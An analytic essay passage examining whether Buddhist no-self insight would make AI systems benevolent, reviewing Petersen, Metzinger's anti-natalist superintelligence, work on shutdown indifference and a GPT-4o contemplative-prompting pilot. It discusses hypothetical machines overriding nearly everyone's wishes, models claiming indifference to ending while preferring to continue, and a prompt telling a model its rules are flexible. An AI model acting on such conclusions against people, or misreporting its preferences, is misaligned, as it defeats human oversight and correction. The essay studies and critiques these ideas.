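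We also don't know whether any of these people had lost the self. Yamazaki vouched for Sugimoto, but could judge him only by his words and bearing. In *Models of the Stages of Awakening*, Daniel Ingram, who is well known for describing stages of meditation, calls most maps of awakening "seriously problematic". A defender of the tradition can therefore always say that an abusive teacher was never awakened. In *An Ethical Critique of Wartime Zen*, Victoria (2015) asks whether Zen leaders who supported the war could have been enlightened. His earlier answer was that they were, but only in a kind of meditation that isn't truly Buddhist. If awakening includes kindness by definition, observing awakened people can't show whether care survives the loss of self. Scott Edelstein makes a more modest claim in a book excerpt published by Tricycle, that spiritual insight doesn't remove all of a teacher's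 moral blind spots, though the wisest teachers have relatively few.

Even without base rates, the record shows that sincere commitment to no-self is not enough to make people care for everyone. Uchiyama and Sugimoto were both Buddhists who meditated and were prepared to die for their beliefs. Uchiyama based his faith on a line from the Lotus Sutra in which the speaker calls all living beings his children. Sugimoto's faith extended care to the emperor and his subjects, but not to the people he died fighting.

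## Applying the human evidence to artificial agents

Some philosophers and AI researchers hope that insight into no-self can help us build safe machines, although Uchiyama and Sugimoto took opposite lessons from related teachings, which may count against it as a guide. The human cases could support two conclusions about AI. One is that human values would survive in a machine with a better ontology than ours, because they have survived in people who stopped believing in a self. The other is that an intelligent agent that recognizes there is no self will become benevolent, whatever its earlier goals.

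These conclusions are in tension. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If an agent's values survive a change in its beliefs about what exists, this machine will keep its goal after it learns that there are no selves. If insight changes what agents want, the machine may become kind, but a machine that started out kind might change too. Anyone who holds both conclusions must explain why learning the truth about selves would preserve good goals but replace bad ones.

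### Petersen's machine that learns what to want

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, looks for such a reason, relying mostly on claims that Bostrom himself accepts. The argument goes like this.

1. Nobody can write out a complex goal completely in advance. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a world with no paper left.
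2. A superintelligence with a complex goal therefore has to learn its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake.
3. It learns them by looking for coherence among its beliefs and the possible versions of its goals.
4. Coherent plans require an agent to cooperate with its future selves.
5. Software can copy itself and swap memories, so there is no sharp line between its future self and another agent that carries on its goals.
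6. There is no sharp line in the past either, so the machine's goals continue those of the people who designed it.
7. Those people's goals are connected to everyone else's in the same way. The machine will therefore look for coherence among the goals of all creatures, and Petersen thinks this plausibly just is ethical reasoning.

Step 3 answers a puzzle that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If a machine changes its final goal for a reason, it must have a standard that the old goal failed to meet, and that standard looks like its real final goal. If it changes the goal for no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Petersen replies that coherence can guide the change without being a goal itself. For example, a machine that doesn't believe in a substance called phlebotinum cannot coherently aim to make paperclips from it. The goal plays no part in de Blanc's mapping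 between models, but Petersen's machine would adjust its beliefs and goals to fit each other.

For step 4, Petersen uses Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street imagined how such a person, whom she calls Hortense, would have to live. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she might hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen thinks Hortense is too divided to count clearly as one person, and that a coherent agent must treat its later selves as partners.

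Steps 6 and 7 turn this cooperation into ethics. The paperclip machine would work out why its designers wanted paperclips and make ones that people could use. Even if a designer had wanted to turn everyone into paperclips, the machine would see that her goals had also grown out of other people's, and it would have no clear point at which to stop tracing them back.

The move from step 5 to step 7 is the weakest part of the argument. Bostrom suggested telling software agents apart by their values, as "teleological threads", when bodies and memories no longer separate them. This removes the boundary between agents with the same goal, but not between agents with different goals. A thousand copies of the paperclip machine might readily give up their existence for each other and still care nothing for people, much as Ōkubo's ideal soldier became one with his superior and fought everyone else. Petersen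 answers that a machine still working out its goals can't yet identify its thread. That is a fair reply for a machine that is still learning, but it offers less protection once the machine has settled on a goal.

Step 6 is Petersen's own addition to Bostrom's claims, and people don't usually reason that way about their own origins. They know that evolution gave them sexual desire because it led to children, and they use contraception anyway. A woman can understand why her father hoped she would take over his shop and still open a bakery instead. Knowing what one's predecessors intended may help clarify an unclear goal, but going against their wishes isn't obviously incoherent.

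Even a machine that wanted to combine everyone's goals would need to decide how much weight to give each. Suppose there are 8 billion people, and the machine runs 72 billion copies of itself that all want paperclips. If every agent's goals count once, paperclips get 90 per cent of the weight. The machine could treat its copies as a single agent because they share a goal, but then a billion people who want clean water would also count as one. Giving each human equal weight requires a way to count humans, but step 5 has just made the boundaries between agents unclear.

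Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. This Caligula could stop seeing any boundary between himself and others and keep his goal, but he would no longer exempt himself from the suffering. Śāntideva avoided that result by assuming that suffering is bad, and Petersen's machine needs a similar starting point.

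Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be "superethical" at about 30 per cent, and admits that the argument doesn't cover a machine with a goal simple enough to specify in advance. For example, an engineer might define a paperclip by its alloy, shape and size, and ask for as many as possible. Petersen says we would still be in serious trouble if that goal were enough to drive a superintelligence.

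### A compassionate machine that wants nobody to exist

A machine that starts out benevolent might also reach a conclusion that horrifies the people it cares about. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) describes a superintelligence that respects human interests and knows far more than people do about their minds. It discovers that conscious creatures suffer much more than they realise, and that evolution built them to deceive themselves about this. It also concludes that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it decides that it would be best if no more self-conscious beings came into existence on Earth.

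Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence, at least as a human being, is bad. Metzinger notes that anti-natalists generally want humanity to end peacefully, by people having no more children, and don't call for killing anyone. He presents the scenario as a tool for thinking about AI and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

People in the scenario reject the machine's conclusion because of what Metzinger calls existence bias, a readiness to do almost anything to keep existing. He connects it with *bhava-taṇhā*, the Buddha's term for the craving for existence. The superintelligence lacks this craving and would end its own existence if it saw good reason to. In that respect it is very unlike the Tibetan monastics, who had studied no-self for years and mostly kept the last dose of medicine for themselves.

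An agent's judgment of whether life is good can reverse while its compassion stays equally strong. Suppose a life contains 60 units of happiness and 50 of suffering, and a person counts suffering double. Happiness and suffering alone then give the life a value of 60 − 2 × 50 = −40. But the person also gives 50 points to being alive, apart from how it feels, so the total is +10 and they are glad to have been born. A machine that dismisses those 50 points as a bias gets −40, even though it cares about suffering as much as the person does and agrees about how much there is.

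It therefore matters a great deal whether those 50 points reflect a bias or a value. A grandmother who is in pain most days may want to live until her granddaughter's wedding. If Metzinger's machine treated that wish as a symptom of existence bias, it would dismiss her love for her granddaughter along with her attachment to life, and would presumably misunderstand what she values.

Gloor makes a similar objection in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, published on the Center on Long-Term Risk's blog about reducing suffering. Gloor thinks existence bias is a useful idea and sees many reasons for putting suffering first, but argues that a view that considers only how life feels leaves out people's goals and what gives their lives meaning.

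Gloor also argues that the most important choice in Metzinger's scenario is how to teach the machine ethics, since there is probably no single correct way, and that the scenario leaves this choice open. A machine that inferred people's values from their choices could never conclude that they were biased, because it would treat every choice as a sign of what they value. Another machine might ask what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent, but people's wishes conflict, and there are many ways to resolve the conflicts. The machine reaches anti-natalism only if its creators gave it a method that let it overrule nearly everyone.

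People setting up such a machine would have to choose how far it could depart from their present views. Ruling out anti-natalism in advance might protect a prejudice, as earlier generations protected theirs, but if they ruled out nothing, they could end up with "progress" unconnected to anything they cared about. Gloor prefers a compromise that people with very different values could support and that includes comparatively little suffering. This would probably exclude universal anti-natalism but allow another possibility Metzinger mentions, in which the machine helps people change their brains and live in a selfless kind of awareness.

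Petersen's machine would probably not reach Metzinger's conclusion, because it looks for coherence among everyone's goals and most people want to live. Neither machine gives its own survival special importance, but they differ over whether other people's wish to survive should count, and understanding no-self does not settle that question.

Some authors want to build machines with the indifference that Metzinger imagines. *Existential Indifference* (2026) argues that a superintelligence can be safe only if it does not care about its own continuation, and compares this indifference with anattā. Such a machine would presumably be easier to switch off. But Ishihara's ideal soldier was also indifferent to his own survival, and this made him more useful to whoever gave the orders. A machine may also need some concern for its own continuation to look after people properly. A hospital's system,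 for example, should not be indifferent to whether it shuts down halfway through an operation.

The paper also raises the problem of sincerity that makes the Tibetan survey hard to interpret. A model that writes as if it doesn't mind ending may really be indifferent, or it may have learned to write that way while still preferring not to end. According to the paper, measuring outputs alone can't settle which is true.

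### Four principles for a wiser machine

Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025), in *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, make the most detailed proposal for giving machines Buddhist insights. They fear that rules imposed from outside will fail once a machine is much cleverer than the people enforcing them, so they want it to understand the world in a way that leads to good behaviour. They recommend four principles:

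- mindfulness, which means monitoring one's own reasoning and noticing when a harmful subgoal appears
- emptiness, which means treating every goal, belief and value as provisional
- non-duality, which means seeing the boundary between self and other as constructed
- boundless care, which means concern for the flourishing of all beings without favouritism.

They express these in the mathematics of active inference, a theory in which an agent perceives and acts so as to reduce the errors in its predictions. For emptiness, they introduce a number α that controls how strongly the agent relies on what it already believes. With p(s) as the agent's prior belief in a possibility s, and p(o|s) as how well s predicts an observation o, minimising the quantity in their formula gives

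new belief in s ∝ p(o|s) × p(s)^α

The parameter α sets how much a reasoner's prior beliefs count. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner has α = 1, and a lower α makes prior beliefs count for less. Suppose a machine gives odds of 9 to 1 that it should make paperclips at any cost rather than stop when people object. It then sees evidence that favours stopping by 3 to 1. With α = 1, it still favours paperclips by 3 to 1. With α = 0.5, its prior odds shrink to 3 to 1 and the evidence cancels them, so the machine is undecided, which is better than favouring paperclips.

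But lowering α weakens good convictions too. Suppose the machine starts with odds of 9 to 1 that people's suffering matters, and someone gives it a clever argument of the same force against this. Lowering α to 0.5 reduces its confidence after the argument from 75 per cent to 50 per cent. Liang Su made much the same complaint about Chan teachers.

Laukkonen and colleagues recognise this danger and warn of "cold wisdom", in which someone grasps emptiness or non-duality as an idea without becoming compassionate. They say they add boundless care because the other insights may not ensure benevolence. In their mathematical model, they add it by making the agent especially sensitive to signs that others are in distress. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the designers supply the care. Laukkonen and colleagues also say they chose all four principles because these describe reality rather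 than prescribe morals. It is hard to see how concern for everyone's flourishing describes reality in the way that impermanence does.

Laukkonen and colleagues base their case that insight encourages kindness partly on research with human meditators, including the sceptical review by Kreplin and colleagues. They mention problems with the field's methods and acknowledge that people can misuse contemplative insights. They hope to prevent such misuse by making the insights part of the machine's model of the world, but a guru who misuses the teaching of emptiness may also sincerely believe it.

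### Prompting a model to be selfless

Laukkonen and colleagues also ran a pilot experiment with GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. They took 100 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark of prompts that invite harmful answers, such as how to cheat in a test or ruin someone's reputation. They gave the model each request on its own and then with six different sets of instructions. GPT-4o also gave each answer an overall score from 0 to 100.

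| Instructions added to the request | Average score | Gain over no instructions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | – |
| Emptiness | 64.7 | 5.2 (not significant) |
| Questioning one's prior beliefs | 68.9 | 9.4 |
| Mindfulness | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Non-duality | 71.3 | 11.8 |
| Boundless care | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| All four principles | 74.7 | 15.3 |

The full set of instructions produced a large gain of nearly one standard deviation. Emptiness alone helped least, as expected if no-self needs to be joined with compassion. However, the emptiness instructions also told the model to treat its rules as flexible guidelines, which is risky when it faces harmful requests. The statistical test treated the seven sets of answers as independent, though all were responses to the same 100 requests. Comparing the answers request by request might have shown that the small gain from emptiness was real.

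The scores measure more than safety. Wisdom, empathetic tone and constructive guidance together make up 40 per cent of the total, and a model prompted with a paragraph about compassion will sound more compassionate. If the overall scores follow the stated weights, a rise of 38 points on those three criteria would account for the whole gain even if the answers were no less harmful. When someone asked for help with cheating in a test, GPT-4o simply refused without extra instructions. With the instructions on boundless care, it sympathised and suggested talking to the teacher. The second answer is kinder, but neither helped with the cheating. In another example, the instructions did seem to make the model safer. Without them, it explained how to attack someone's moral character, but with all four principles it steered the user towards an honest conversation.

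The experiment also can't separate the effects of no-self and care. The non-duality prompt included an instruction to consider the well-being of everyone involved, and the boundless-care prompt included the idea that self and other are not ultimately separate. Comparing them is like comparing two groups of monks who have both studied emptiness and compassion. The prompt to question prior beliefs was the closest to a control, because it had the model consider ethics and the harm different answers could do. But it also had the model treat all its beliefs and goals as provisional. No prompt had the model consider harms without adding a contemplative idea, and one that did might have worked just as well.

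Even a better-controlled result would be weak evidence about motivation, because language models can adopt many different characters. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) tested whether GPT-3.5, an older model, could follow prompts to be altruistic, cooperative, competitive or selfish in games involving money. If a model shares money when asked to be altruistic and keeps it when asked to be selfish, its generosity mostly reflects the request. Similarly, if a person gives up their seat because an experimenter has just told them to be kind, that is not evidence that they have lost their sense of self.

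Newer work has not settled whether the principles help. In *Toward Contemplative LLM*, Sprigler (2026) describes a framework for testing contemplative prompts in mental health. Sprigler says it is still hard to assess whether and how the principles improve a model's behaviour as new models and benchmarks keep appearing.

An experiment that would take years with people could be fairly quick with models. Researchers could train copies of one model on teaching about no-self, on compassion, on both, or on unrelated text of the same length. They would then remove any instructions and give all four copies tasks in which helping someone conflicts with finishing the job. Graders who didn't know which copy they were judging would score the help itself and ignore the tone. Another test could recreate Sugimoto's case by telling a model that there is no self and that its only duty is to obey an emperor.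 If the model became more willing to harm people for the emperor, the no-self teaching would have strengthened a bad goal.

Laukkonen and colleagues propose changing how models are trained as well as how they are prompted. In one proposal, a model would criticise and revise its answers during training using a written charter of contemplative values. In another, it would be rewarded whenever its written reasoning shows one of the four qualities. That may teach it to write that self and other are not separate, whether or not the idea affects what it does next. The Tibetan monastics may have learned their answers about their future selves in a similar way.

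### What people have that a machine may lack

Some AI researchers worry about the opposite mistake, teaching machines that they *do* have human selves. A language model learns from writing by people who fear death and defend their interests. It is also unclear whether a model's "I" should refer to one conversation, the trained program that can run thousands of conversations at once, or a whole series of related programs. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a loop in which people address a model as though it had a personal self, and records of those conversations become training data for later models. If developers let this continue, machines might come to act as if they feared deletion, even though nothing about software requires that fear. But training a model to say it has no self could hide what is going on inside it just as well.

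People who adopt the doctrine of no-self already have fear, pity and affection, and the doctrine evidently leaves much of this in place. The Tibetan monastics were still afraid of annihilation. Participant 12 lost her feeling for her children, but she had years of habit and kept putting them to bed. A machine has only what its designers and training have given it. It may have learned from human writing how people behave when they love someone, but that doesn't show it has anything that would keep it caring if it came to regard the idea of a person as a mistake.

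Monks also learn how to treat people long before they are supposed to gain insight into no-self. Developers could copy that order by training a machine to care first and introducing no-self later. This might be a sensible precaution, but the human evidence doesn't show that the order matters, because so few people have learned care and no-self separately.

Human beings also depend on others who can correct them. Yates's board removed him, Sogyal's students wrote a public letter, and Zen temples apologised for the war after outsiders challenged them. These corrections all came late, and they happened partly because teachers and temples need supporters. A machine much more capable than the people around it might not need anyone's support, and people who objected to its conclusions might have no way to correct it.

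People are also bad at acting on their conclusions. Parfit expected never to lose his doubts about his own theory, and parents who find Śāntideva convincing still buy birthday presents for their own children first. If Wei Dai is right, most people never fully replace their old picture of the world, and this could be why their values survive. A machine that thoroughly revised its ontology, and then searched for the action that ranked highest under its new values, would lose that protection. For example, a powerful machine that calculated that the average life is worth −40 might act on that result, whereas a philosopher would probably just write a book about it.
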